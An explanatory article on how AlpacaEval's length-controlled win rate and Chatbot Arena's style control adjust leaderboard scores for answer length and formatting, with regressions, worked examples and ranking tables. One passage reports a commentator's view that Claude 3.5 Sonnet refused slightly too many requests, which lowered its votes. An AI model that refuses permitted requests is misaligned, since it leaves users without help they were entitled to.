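# Length-controlled win rates and style control: whether length and formatting count as part of answer quality

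## Win rates, human votes and the reasons for adjusting them

Length-controlled win rates and style control are two statistical adjustments to the scores used to rank language models. Both apply to evaluations in which a judge reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Judges tend to pick the longer answer, and the one with more headers, bold text and bullet points. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark developed mostly at Stanford University, corrects its scores for length by default. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote on answers, offers a ranking that corrects for length and formatting together. Statistics alone can't settle whether these corrections are right, because that depends on whether a judge's preference for longer or better formatted answers is an error or a sign of quality.

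Suppose someone asks two models how long to boil an egg. The first replies in one line that a soft yolk takes seven minutes and a hard one takes ten. The second gives the same times under bold headings and adds a bulleted list about pan size, altitude and cooling the egg in iced water. The judge picks the second. The judge may have found the advice about iced water useful, or may have skimmed the answer and mistaken its structure and apparent effort for knowledge. In either case, the record shows only that the second model won.

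### Two ways of collecting verdicts

This procedure is called pairwise evaluation, and a model's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Judges could instead grade each answer separately, say from one to ten. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argued in *Chatbot Arena* that comparisons are more practical with many users, because it is hard to hold everyone to the same grading standard, but anyone can say which of two answers they like better.

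Later evidence supports that choice. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of voters who rejected both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Voters became harder to please but kept preferring the same models. Stable results can still reflect a preference that most voters share, such as one for longer answers, because pairwise comparison doesn't remove it.

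In AlpacaEval the judge is itself a language model. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), the model under evaluation answers the same 805 instructions as a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in late 2023. A judge that also runs on GPT-4 Turbo reads the two answers to each instruction in random order and outputs a probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of those probabilities, as a percentage. If there were only four instructions and the judge returned 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the win rate would be 50%, which is also what the baseline scores against itself. A full run takes under three minutes and costs less than $10, according to the developers' *AlpacaEval* documentation on PyPI, the public index of Python software, so developers can run it repeatedly while working on a model.

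Chatbot Arena uses human judges and has no fixed questions. A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two models, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. LMSYS, a research group with roots at Berkeley, Stanford and several other universities, started the site in spring 2023. Chiang and colleagues counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the total above three million. Dubois and colleagues treat the Arena as a "silver standard", an imperfect reference that AlpacaEval tries to approximate cheaply. They suspect that internet users may also focus on surface features at the expense of qualities that are harder to check, such as factual accuracy.

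### From verdicts to scores

AlpacaEval compares every model with the same opponent, so a plain win percentage is enough. In the Arena, models face different opponents, and the platform deliberately pairs models of similar strength more often because the results of those contests are less certain. A mediocre model that faced only weak opponents could have a high win rate. The Arena's operators therefore use a form of logistic regression to estimate each model's strength from all the votes at once.

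Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome from measured features. It works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A 75% chance of winning is odds of three to one, which gives log-odds of about 1.10. An even chance gives 0, and a 25% chance gives about −1.10. Probabilities must stay between 0 and 100%, but log-odds can take any value, so the influences of several features can be added together. Each feature has a coefficient, which is the amount that one more unit of the feature adds to the log-odds. A computer searches for the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable.

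The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952, applies this to contests. Each competitor has one strength, and the log-odds that A beats B are A's strength minus B's. If a and b are the two strengths,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

If A beats B three times in four, and B beats C three times in four, A's strength is about 1.10 above B's and B's is about 1.10 above C's. The gap between A and C is then 2.20, which means odds of nine to one, so the model predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time even if the two have never been compared. Arena scores are these strengths rescaled to match chess ratings. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains that a gap of 400 points on this scale means odds of about ten to one. A gap of 100 points gives the higher scorer a 64% chance of winning.

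LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the blog post that introduced style control, shows that this adjustment is close to ordinary regression. Each vote becomes a row of data with +1 in the column of the model on the left, −1 in the column of the model on the right, and 0 in every other model's column. An analyst can then add a column for, say, how much longer the left-hand answer was. Style control adds columns like this to the regression on the Arena's votes, and AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate comes from a similar regression on its model judge's verdicts.

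### Confounders, mediators and direct effects

The effect of adding a column to a regression depends on the kind of variable in it. For example, pupils with private tutors get better exam marks on average, and a parent wants to know how much of the difference the tutoring causes.

Family income is a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Richer families buy more tutoring, and their children would probably do better even without it, so a simple comparison of tutored and untutored pupils counts some of the effect of income as an effect of tutoring. Study time is a mediator, a variable through which the cause produces part of its effect. The tutor sets exercises, the pupil studies longer, and the extra hours raise the mark. The controlled direct effect of tutoring is the difference it would make if every pupil studied the same number of hours, say six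 a week.

Adjusting for income removes a distortion, but adjusting for study time removes part of tutoring's real effect. A parent deciding whether to pay probably wants that part left in, while a head teacher comparing how well two tutors explain algebra may want it out. Neither is making a statistical mistake, because they need different estimates.

In model evaluation, the model corresponds to the tutoring, the length of the answer to the study time, and the judge's verdict to the exam mark. Some models write longer answers than others, and length then sways the judge, so length is a mediator of the model's effect on the verdict. It doesn't confound that effect, because it can't influence which model wrote the answer. Dubois and colleagues likewise treat length as an "undesirable" mediator and present the length-controlled win rate as an estimate in the style of a controlled direct effect.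 But they also call length a confounder in places, and LMSYS use that word throughout, while conceding that what counts as a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation".

This loose use of "confounder" matters because it makes the adjustment sound compulsory. Almost everyone would agree that the tutoring comparison should adjust for family income. Adjusting for a mediator, however, requires someone to decide that the path through it is unwanted, and Dubois and colleagues express that decision with the word "undesirable".

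### Early corrections for length

The disagreement over whether length counts as part of answer quality is older than AlpacaEval and the Arena. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using people's choices between pairs of summaries as the training signal. Human raters preferred the models' summaries to ones written by people. But the models had also learned to write longer summaries, and the researchers acknowledged that length could account for much of the improvement. When they controlled for length, the preference for their models fell by about 5%, though summaries from the largest model still won about 65% of comparisons. They called length a confounding factor but also noted that the right length is implicitly part of the task, since a reader may want brevity or coverage.

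The same project found an early sign that model judges can favour length more than people do. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits to improve existing summaries, then checked whether other judges preferred the edited versions. When the edit shortened the summary, people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time. The project's reward model, a network trained to predict human choices, scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

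A year later, OpenAI researchers working on book summaries accounted for length in their instructions to labellers instead of adjusting the ratings afterwards. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports that they told labellers to imagine each summary had a budget equal to its own length. If one summary had 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and another had 200, the labeller had to judge which used its budget better. The researchers found that length had no significant effect on ratings given under this instruction, so they saw no need for a statistical correction.

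Most later work corrected for length after the answers had been compared. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023) compared models trained on human preferences with models trained on another language model's preferences. Both wrote longer summaries than the ordinary fine-tuned baseline, averaging 161 and 164 characters against 132. Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression on the ratio of the two answers' lengths alone, then used it to predict the win rate at a ratio of 1.0, where both answers are equally long.

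| Comparison with the fine-tuned model | Raw win rate | Win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, trained on AI feedback | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries, trained on human feedback | 73% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue, trained on AI feedback | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue, trained on human feedback | 64% | 61% |

The correction removes more than half of the lead over 50% for summaries but changes the result for dialogue very little. The size of a length effect varies with the task and with the models compared, so no fixed amount can be subtracted to correct for it. Lee and colleagues called their method imperfect because it assumes that the regression has captured the true relation between length and preference. They thought it would be more principled to train the models to write at similar lengths.

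### Why AlpacaEval's developers changed their minds

AlpacaEval started without a length correction because it grew out of AlpacaFarm, a simulator that uses language models in place of human raters and should therefore reproduce the raters' preferences. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) reports that people chose the longer output 62% of the time and the simulated raters 64%. Outputs with lists won 69% of the time with people and 63% with the simulated raters. If people prefer longer answers about as much as the model judge does, a length correction would seem to make the judge agree less with people.

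An earlier edition of the *AlpacaEval* documentation on PyPI reports that when two answers differed noticeably in length, people picked the longer one 64% of the time and the GPT-4 judge did so 68% of the time. The developers suspected that the human figure reflected how they had collected the annotations, from 16 crowd workers, more than any true human bias. One of their checks helps explain the suspicion. A rule that always picks the longer answer matched the majority of human raters 62.2% of the time, almost as often as a single human rater matched the majority of the others (65.7%). The developers had also already reworded the judge's prompt to weaken its tendency to favor longer answers, and they advised against judges that picked the longer answer in more than about 70% of cases. In 2023, then, they tried to choose a judge that was less susceptible to length, but they did not adjust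 the scores for it.

A judge that prefers longer answers, as people do, does little harm while nobody is trying to exploit that preference. But AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, and Dubois and colleagues concluded that model builders could exploit its judge's preference in ways that would probably not have worked on people. In the simplest demonstration, which needs no training, they told the baseline model to answer "with as much detail as possible", and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, its win rate fell to 22.9%. Some of the detailed answers may well have been better, and the experiment can't rule that out. However, people read a leaderboard as a ranking of models, and here the 41-point difference between prompts was larger than most differences between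 models.

The rankings of March 2024 also looked suspicious. Snorkel's version of the open model Mistral, tuned on preference data, had a win rate of 34.9%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%, and its answers were almost twice as long. Dubois and colleagues call the general pattern consistent with the hypothesis that open models had exploited the judge's length bias, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. Any exploitation could have been unintentional, since the summarisers of 2020 also grew wordier simply because their training rewarded what raters chose. The length-controlled win rate became the default that spring, and the raw win rate stayed on the website beside it.

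### GPT-4o-mini and the human vote

In July 2024 the same question came up about human judges. Early Arena results placed GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model from OpenAI, among the very best. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about language models, wrote in Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* that people would expect it to be nowhere near the top three on a test of peak ability. LMSYS published a sample of the contests, and Lambert read them, especially those against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. His two explanations were that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style, full of lists and line breaks, and that Claude refused slightly too many requests.

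LMSYS opened the post that introduced style control by asking why GPT-4o-mini was so good and why Claude ranked so low when people's experience suggested otherwise. Under style control, GPT-4o-mini dropped from 6th place to 11th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. That fits the first of Lambert's explanations. The regression does not address the second, which concerns refusals. A refusal is a failure to do what the user asked, and LMSYS controlled only for length, headers, bold text and lists, though it mentioned that words associated with refusal could be added.

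Adjusting is also harder to justify in the Arena than in AlpacaEval. Dubois and colleagues could justify it by human preferences, because AlpacaEval's judge was a model meant to predict human choices, and builders had found ways to win its approval that would probably not work on a person. Arena votes are themselves human choices, so anyone who wants to correct them needs some other reason to think the voters were wrong, or has to say that the corrected score measures something other than what voters prefer.

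## How AlpacaEval calculates a length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate estimates how often the judge would prefer a model's answers to the baseline's if they were the same length. Dubois and colleagues fit a regression to the judge's existing verdicts, use it to estimate how much length affected them, and then predict what the judge would have decided with no difference in length. The correction needs no new answers or verdicts, and the documentation on PyPI includes a command that applies it to models the judge has already assessed.

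### The three terms of the regression

For each instruction, the regression predicts the verdict from three terms, which add up to log-odds:

log-odds of beating the baseline = θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ

The first term, θ, is specific to the model and the same for every instruction. It represents how good the model's answers are compared with the baseline's, apart from anything the other two terms explain.

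The second is the length term. The length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's answer is d, and s is the standard deviation of that difference across all the instructions. Dividing d by s shows how large each difference is relative to the usual variation for that model. The formula doesn't subtract the average difference, so zero still means that the two answers are equally long. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, then compresses the result into the range from −1 to 1. It turns 1 into 0.76, 2 into 0.96 and 3 into 0.995, so the first increase in length counts for much more than the next. Dubois and colleagues chose tanh because they expected length to have strongly diminishing returns. The coefficient φ sets how much the length term affects the verdict.

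The third term accounts for the instruction's difficulty. If the baseline is much better at coding than at other tasks, for example, most models will lose to it on coding instructions however long their answers are. Each instruction therefore has a difficulty parameter, γ, which is higher where the baseline is easier to beat, and ψ measures how closely the model's results follow that pattern. The choice of model can't change how hard an instruction is for the baseline, so this term is not a mediator. Dubois and colleagues include it to explain variation in the verdicts that would otherwise make the other estimates less precise.

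To get the adjusted score, the software sets d to zero. Since tanh(0) is 0, the length term disappears, and what remains is

length-controlled win rate = 100 × the average, over all 805 instructions, of 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + ψγ)).

### A worked example

In this example, a model has θ = −0.2 and φ = 0.8, the instruction has γ = 0, and the model's answer is one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's. The length term is 0.8 × (−0.76), or about −0.61. Adding the model term gives log-odds of −0.81, or a 31% chance of winning. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.2 and the chance of winning is 45%. The regression therefore attributes 14 points of the model's deficit to brevity and the remaining 5 points, from 45% to 50%, to the model itself.

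The same model gets these predictions at other lengths:

| Length of the answer compared with the baseline's | Predicted win rate | After length control |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations shorter | 27% | 45% |
| One standard deviation shorter | 31% | 45% |
| Equal | 45% | 45% |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% | 45% |
| Two standard deviations longer | 64% | 45% |

The middle column shows that developers have a reason to make models wordier. This model is slightly worse than the baseline at equal length, yet it wins most comparisons if its answers are one standard deviation longer. The right-hand column is constant because the example holds θ constant, which assumes that the extra words change only the length. If a longer answer is also more useful, the regression has to divide the credit between θ and φ using only the verdicts and the lengths.

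### Which numbers models share

Each model has its own θ, φ and ψ, but all models share the same 805 values of γ. These have to be shared because the judge gives one verdict per instruction for each model, so estimating 805 difficulties from a single model's results would involve as many unknowns as data points. With more than 120 models on the leaderboard, each instruction has more than 120 verdicts, which is enough to tell whether it is hard or easy for the baseline.

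Dubois and colleagues fit the regression in two stages. They first fit all the models jointly, with ψ fixed at one, and keep only the estimated instruction difficulties. Then they estimate each model's θ, φ and ψ separately from its own 805 verdicts. For a leaderboard of 128 models, the procedure estimates 3 × 128 + 805 = 1,189 parameters from about 103,000 verdicts.

Because each model is fitted separately, adding a new one to the leaderboard doesn't change the existing scores. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that re-estimating the difficulties each time would make them more accurate, but they didn't think the improvement was worth constantly updating every model's score.

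Because each model is fitted separately, its correction depends on how the judge's verdicts vary with the length of that model's own answers relative to the baseline's. If the judge favours a model more often when it writes more, after allowing for the difficulty of the instructions, φ is positive and the model's score is corrected. If the verdicts hardly vary with length, the score hardly changes. The estimate therefore requires each model to have written answers of varied lengths, including some close to the baseline's, a requirement that statisticians call positivity.

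The fitting procedure includes a weak penalty on large values of φ. Without it, a developer could shorten a model's bad answers to a few characters, and the regression would attribute the losses to their shortness. The penalty makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first and to length only afterwards.

### Why the result is still a win rate

The length-controlled score can still be read as a win rate because swapping the two competitors reverses the sign of every term in the formula. This includes the length term, since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). The two competitors' scores therefore add up to 100%. In the worked example, the model beats the baseline 45% of the time after length control, so the baseline beats the model 55% of the time. A baseline compared with itself has log-odds of zero and scores 50%.

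The formula can also predict the win rate between two models that no judge has compared. In March 2024, Claude 3 Opus had a length-controlled win rate of 40.4% against the baseline, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had 30.2%. If we ignore the instruction terms, those are log-odds of −0.39 and −0.84. The difference of 0.45 implies that Claude would beat GPT-4 about 61% of the time at equal length. Dubois and colleagues use the full calculation to predict the leaderboard with any other model as the baseline.

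A length-controlled win rate averages a regression's predictions for hypothetical answers, whereas a raw win rate averages the judge's verdicts on actual answers.

### The leaderboard of March 2024

The correction was large enough to reorder the leaderboard. Dubois and colleagues published the raw and adjusted scores as they stood on 19 March 2024, and a selection shows how unevenly the change fell:

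| Model | Average answer length (baseline = 100) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 100 | 50.0% | 50.0% | none |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 76 | 26.5% | 36.6% | up 5 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version (gpt4_0613) | 56 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Snorkel's Mistral, best of 16 | 128 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |
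| Mistral Medium | 73 | 21.9% | 28.6% | none |
| Guanaco 13B | 87 | 3.5% | 3.0% | down 12 |

Before AlpacaEval corrected for length, Snorkel's model, which picks the best of sixteen drafts, had a win rate 19 points higher than the June 2023 GPT-4's. After the correction, it was 0.2 points lower. GPT-4's answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, and the correction almost doubled its win rate.

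Average length alone doesn't predict the size of the change in win rate. Qwen1.5 and Mistral Medium wrote answers of similar length, but Qwen gained about 10 points and Mistral Medium about 7. Guanaco lost half a point even though its answers were shorter than the baseline's on average. These differences arise because the regression estimates the effect of length from each model's own results, rather than adding a fixed bonus for brevity.

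These shifts show that the choice between raw and adjusted scores can change which of two models ranks higher, but not which ranking is right. To support the adjusted ranking, Dubois and colleagues rely mainly on its closer match with Chatbot Arena's.

### Two other ways to correct for length

Dubois and colleagues tested two other kinds of correction that AlpacaEval users had proposed. One, the length-balanced win rate, splits the instructions into those where the model's answer was longer than the baseline's and those where it was shorter, then averages the win rates of the two groups. Suppose a model wrote the longer answer on 700 instructions and won 40% of them, and wrote the shorter answer on 105 and won 20% of them. Its raw win rate would be 37%, but its length-balanced win rate would be 30%.

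This method assumes it is fair to weight a model's long and short answers equally. It puts an answer one word longer than the baseline's in the same group as one three times as long, so it doesn't compare answers of equal length. It is also unstable when one group is small. In the example, half of the final score depends on 105 verdicts, so changing ten of them would move that score by almost 5 points, but the raw win rate by little more than 1.

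A length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by some function of the answers' lengths. The simplest version would divide by the ratio of the two lengths, but then a model that won 60% of the time with answers half as long as the baseline's would score 120%. The version that worked best in the tests divides by a logistic function of the average difference in length, which grows more gently. Normalising applies a standard discount for verbosity, so two models with the same raw win rate and the same average difference in length get the same score, even if length influenced the judge's verdicts on only one of them.

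The length-controlled win rate matched Chatbot Arena more closely than either alternative, and it changed least when the developers prompted models to be brief or detailed. Cutting answers short inflated the normalised rate less than the length-controlled rate, and the balanced rate much more. Dubois and colleagues call the normalised rate's results surprisingly good for such a simple method. They chose length control partly because it estimates a direct effect and people can read the result as a win rate.

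Length control also makes an assumption about fairness, namely that people want to compare the two models as if their answers were equally long. Dubois and colleagues list this among the method's limitations. For the question about boiling an egg, it means predicting how the model with the one-line reply would have fared if its answer had been as long as the other model's. Someone who only wanted to know the number of minutes may have no use for that prediction.

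### Use in 2025 and 2026

AlpacaEval's public leaderboard is out of date. According to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary page by the software vendor Klu, the latest official file dates from 27 December 2024 and contains none of the frontier models released in 2026. Researchers still use the length-controlled win rate to compare methods of training smaller models.

For instance, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) used the length-controlled win rate as their main measure in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. In each round of their method, a model answers prompts, another model rates those answers alongside a stronger model's, and the first model learns from the pairs with clearly different ratings. Three rounds raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, from 31.7% to 45.3%. The study used GPT-4o as both judge and baseline instead of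 AlpacaEval's defaults, so readers can't compare the 45.3% with scores on the public leaderboard. GPT-4o had also rated the training answers. Length control removes only the estimated effect of length, so it wouldn't correct for any preference GPT-4o has for models that learned from its own ratings.

The small model also outscored Llama 3.1 70B, which has nearly nine times as many parameters. Tsai and colleagues warn against reading much into this kind of result. An 8B model trained by a different method had already scored 44.7% on the public leaderboard, while the 70B model from the same family scored 34.4%, so beating a larger model from the same family on this measure isn't enough to show that a training method is better.

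Many papers report both raw and length-controlled scores, which lets readers see how much of a result depends on length. According to *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), AlpacaEval has three official metrics: the average probability of winning, the share of outright wins, and the length-controlled win rate. In *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), the model that had only learned to imitate example answers wrote the longest replies, averaging 312 tokens, and scored 4.6 points lower under length control, the largest gap of any method compared. The baseline was text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that AlpacaEval's developers had already replaced with GPT-4 Turbo.

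Some of these papers report very small differences. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) claims the best result on both scores for its method, with a raw win rate 0.55 points above one competitor's and a length-controlled rate 0.66 points above another's. On 805 instructions, a win rate of about 25% has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points if each verdict counts as a win or a loss. Leads of about half a point therefore need stronger evidence, whether or not the win rates are corrected for length.

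A higher length-controlled win rate doesn't mean that a model writes less, either. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) interprets a higher rate as better judged performance after the adjustment, not as direct evidence of shorter answers. In *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhu, Tao and colleagues trained models to adapt answers to a user's profile and scored them with a version of the regression that leaves out instruction difficulty. One model averaged 995 tokens per answer, and length control moved its win rate only from 51.65% to 51.78%. Another averaged 447 tokens and went from 62.64% to 64.07%. The wordier model's win rate didn't fall, because the method subtracts an estimated effect of length on the verdicts and doesn't penalize length itself.

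Other researchers use AlpacaEval's instructions without the length correction, sometimes because their software doesn't support it. The *alpaca eval* page for EvalScope, a general toolkit for testing models, lists the length-controlled win rate as not currently supported. Two papers from 2026 address length in the judge's instructions instead. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* used a GPT-4.1 mini judge with instructions not to prefer an answer merely because it was longer, and reported only raw win rates. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* gave the same judge instructions not to use length or formatting as a substitute for judging what the answers meant.

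Instructing the judge not to favour length still lets it reward a long answer for being more complete. But this works only if the judge can follow the instruction, and AlpacaEval's original GPT-4 judge kept favouring longer answers even after the benchmark's developers reworded its prompt. A newer judge may do better, but researchers have to test whether it does before relying on it.

### Length control in Arena-Hard-v2

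Arena-Hard-v2, another automatic benchmark in which a model judge compares answers with a baseline's, also controls for length. According to *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), it fits a Bradley-Terry model to the judge's existing verdicts and includes the relative length of the two answers as an extra feature. AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each model, whereas Arena-Hard-v2 uses a single regression to estimate the models' strengths and the effect of length together. Each model's correction in Arena-Hard-v2 therefore depends partly on how the judge responded to length in the other models' answers.

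Weng and colleagues used this correction to check a training method meant to shorten answers without making them worse. The method gives shorter answers a bonus, but only if they score above average for quality. Across three benchmarks, Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote about 32% fewer tokens when trained this way than when trained on quality alone, counting both its reasoning and its final answers.

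| Version of Qwen3-4B | Hard prompts, raw | Hard prompts, length-controlled | Creative writing, raw | Creative writing, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 15.63 | 15.03 | 16.53 | 18.93 |
| Trained on quality alone | 21.03 | 16.60 | 48.20 | 46.20 |
| Trained with the bonus for brevity | 20.40 | 17.30 | 50.47 | 48.33 |

On hard prompts, length control cut the score of the model trained for brevity from 20.40 to 17.30. The model trained on quality alone fell from 21.03 to 16.60, which put it behind the brevity model. Their uncertainty ranges after length control overlap (16.0 to 18.4 for the brevity model and 15.2 to 18.0 for the other), and Weng and colleagues don't treat the difference as statistically significant. Length control changed the comparison with the untrained model much more. It reduced the apparent gain from training on quality alone from 5.4 points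 to 1.6 on hard prompts, but only from 31.7 to 27.3 on creative writing.

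## How Chatbot Arena controls for style

Style control estimates how the models on Chatbot Arena would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting. The Arena has no fixed baseline like AlpacaEval's, so style control compares the two answers within each vote.

### The regression with and without style features

In the Bradley-Terry model behind ordinary Arena scores, the log-odds that model A beats model B are simply a − b, the difference between their strengths. Style control adds a term for each of the four style features:

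log-odds that A beats B = a − b + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄

The first feature, z₁, measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, in tokens. The other three do the same for markdown headers, bold text and lists. A feature is positive when A's answer has more of what it measures and negative when B's has more. Each c is the coefficient of the corresponding feature.

LMSYS describe the length difference as having its own Arena score, like each model. That score counts toward whichever side wrote the longer answer. When model A wins with a longer answer, length gets part of the credit, and how much depends on how well longer answers did in all the other votes. Chatbot Arena estimates the models' strengths and the style coefficients together, so each affects the other.

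For example, suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, which is log-odds of about 0.41, or a lead of 70 points on the Arena's scale. Suppose A's answer is also longer every time, by an amount that adds 0.25 to the log-odds. That leaves about 0.16 for the difference in strength. With style control, A would lead by only 27 points and would be expected to win about 54% of votes if the two models wrote equally long answers.

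### How style control measures a difference

LMSYS calculate each feature by dividing the difference between the two answers by their sum, then normalising the result:

z = normalise [ (A's value − B's value) / (A's value + B's value) ]

Chatbot Arena divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. Its developers explain why with two pairs of answers that both differ by 20 tokens. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens are roughly the same length, but an answer of 40 tokens is twice as long as one of 20. The division gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02, for the first pair and 20/60, or about 0.33, for the second. An answer twice as long as the other always gets 0.33. The fraction grows more slowly as the gap widens. It is 0.5 for an answer three times as long and 0.82 for one ten times as long, and it can't exceed 1.

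AlpacaEval's length term would treat these two pairs the same, because it gives 20 extra tokens the same weight in a short answer as in a long one.

The division works better for lengths than for counts of headers or lists, which are often zero. Taken literally, the formula gives an answer with one header and an answer with twelve the same maximum value of 1 when either is compared with an answer that has none. If neither answer has a header, the fraction is zero over zero, so any program that uses the formula needs an extra rule for that case.

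In the example about boiling an egg, suppose the one-line reply has 20 tokens and the formatted one has 180. The formatted answer's length fraction is 160/200, or 0.8, and its fractions for headers, bold text and lists are all 1. If it wins, style control attributes part of the win to each of these four features and the rest to the model's strength.

LMSYS don't define the normalising step in their post. Normalising usually means subtracting a feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that one unit is a typical difference for that feature. This would fit their remark that coefficients must be properly normalised before they are compared. Without this step, a coefficient could look large only because its feature varies little.

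### The coefficients of August 2024

When LMSYS introduced style control in August 2024, it published coefficients from three versions of the regression. One included all four features, one left out length, and one left out the markdown features.

| Feature | All four features | Without length | Without markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
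| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

The length coefficient of 0.249 means that if two models are equally strong and their answers have the same formatting, an answer one unit longer has about a 56% chance of winning. On the Arena's scale, 400 points equal odds of ten to one, so 0.249 corresponds to 400 × 0.249 / ln(10), or about 43 points. Both conversions assume the published coefficients are in natural log-odds, as the formula in the post implies.

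The number of extra words in one unit depends on the standard deviation, which the post doesn't report. If it were 0.33, for instance, an answer one unit ahead would be twice as long as its rival. A developer therefore can't use the coefficient to work out how many points another hundred words would add.

The markdown coefficients are much smaller. One more unit of lists adds about 5 points, and one more unit of all three markdown features together adds about 13. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor and the markdown effects were secondary.

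Without length in the regression, however, the coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111, or from 5 points to 19, and the coefficient for bold text almost triples. Both versions use the same votes. Longer answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, so when length is left out, the coefficients for these features also reflect some of the voters' preference for longer answers.

Much of the apparent advantage of lists in these votes was an advantage of longer answers. Length, however, predicted the winner almost as strongly whether or not the regression also counted lists and headers. Removing the markdown features raises the length coefficient only from 0.249 to 0.267.

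A style coefficient therefore estimates how well a feature predicts votes after allowing for the other features in the regression. It doesn't measure how votes would change if someone added a bulleted list to an answer. The coefficient for length has the same limitation, since it can include the influence of anything else that tends to come with longer answers but isn't in the regression.

### How the rankings changed

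The Arena gives models the same rank when the votes don't clearly separate their scores. In August 2024, five models shared sixth place in the raw ranking. With style control, their ranks ranged from fourth to eighteenth.

| Model | Raw rank | Length only | Markdown only | Full style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest (OpenAI) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-2 (xAI) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
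| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, August version (Google) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini (xAI) | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2-mini fell furthest, from 6th to 18th, a larger drop than that of GPT-4o-mini, whose high rank had prompted the work. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first in every version of the ranking, so its lead did not depend on the length or formatting of its answers.

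Ranks can hide part of the effect of style control because they also depend on how other models' scores move. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but it ranked sixth overall both before and after. Of the models that had shared sixth place with it, GPT-4o-mini, Grok-2-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash dropped below it, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved above it.

Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus up only two places, while controlling for markdown alone moved it up eight, even though length was the stronger predictor of votes. This is partly because the markdown coefficients are larger when length is not controlled for. The rest of the gap is probably due to how Claude 3 Opus's answers compare with its opponents'. The correction to a model's score is roughly the coefficient multiplied by the average difference between its answers and its opponents', so a model that writes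 half a unit more than its opponents loses about 22 points for length. A model of average length loses nothing, however large the length coefficient is, but it may still gain from the markdown correction if it uses much less markdown than its opponents.

The changes were often larger on hard prompts, which the Arena ranks separately. GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 5th to 13th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2nd to joint first. Correcting for length alone or markdown alone would have put GPT-4o-mini 7th, so neither correction accounts for its whole fall, although the two overlap.

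### One set of coefficients for every model

Style control uses the same four coefficients for all models, so it assumes that one more unit of length helps every model equally. AlpacaEval instead estimates a separate length coefficient for each model.

Suppose two models both write answers half a unit longer than their opponents'. Each extra unit of length adds 0.4 to the first model's log-odds of winning but only 0.1 to the second's. If both models had equal influence on the regression, the shared coefficient would be about 0.25, and each model would lose about 22 points. With separate coefficients, the first would lose 35 points and the second 9.

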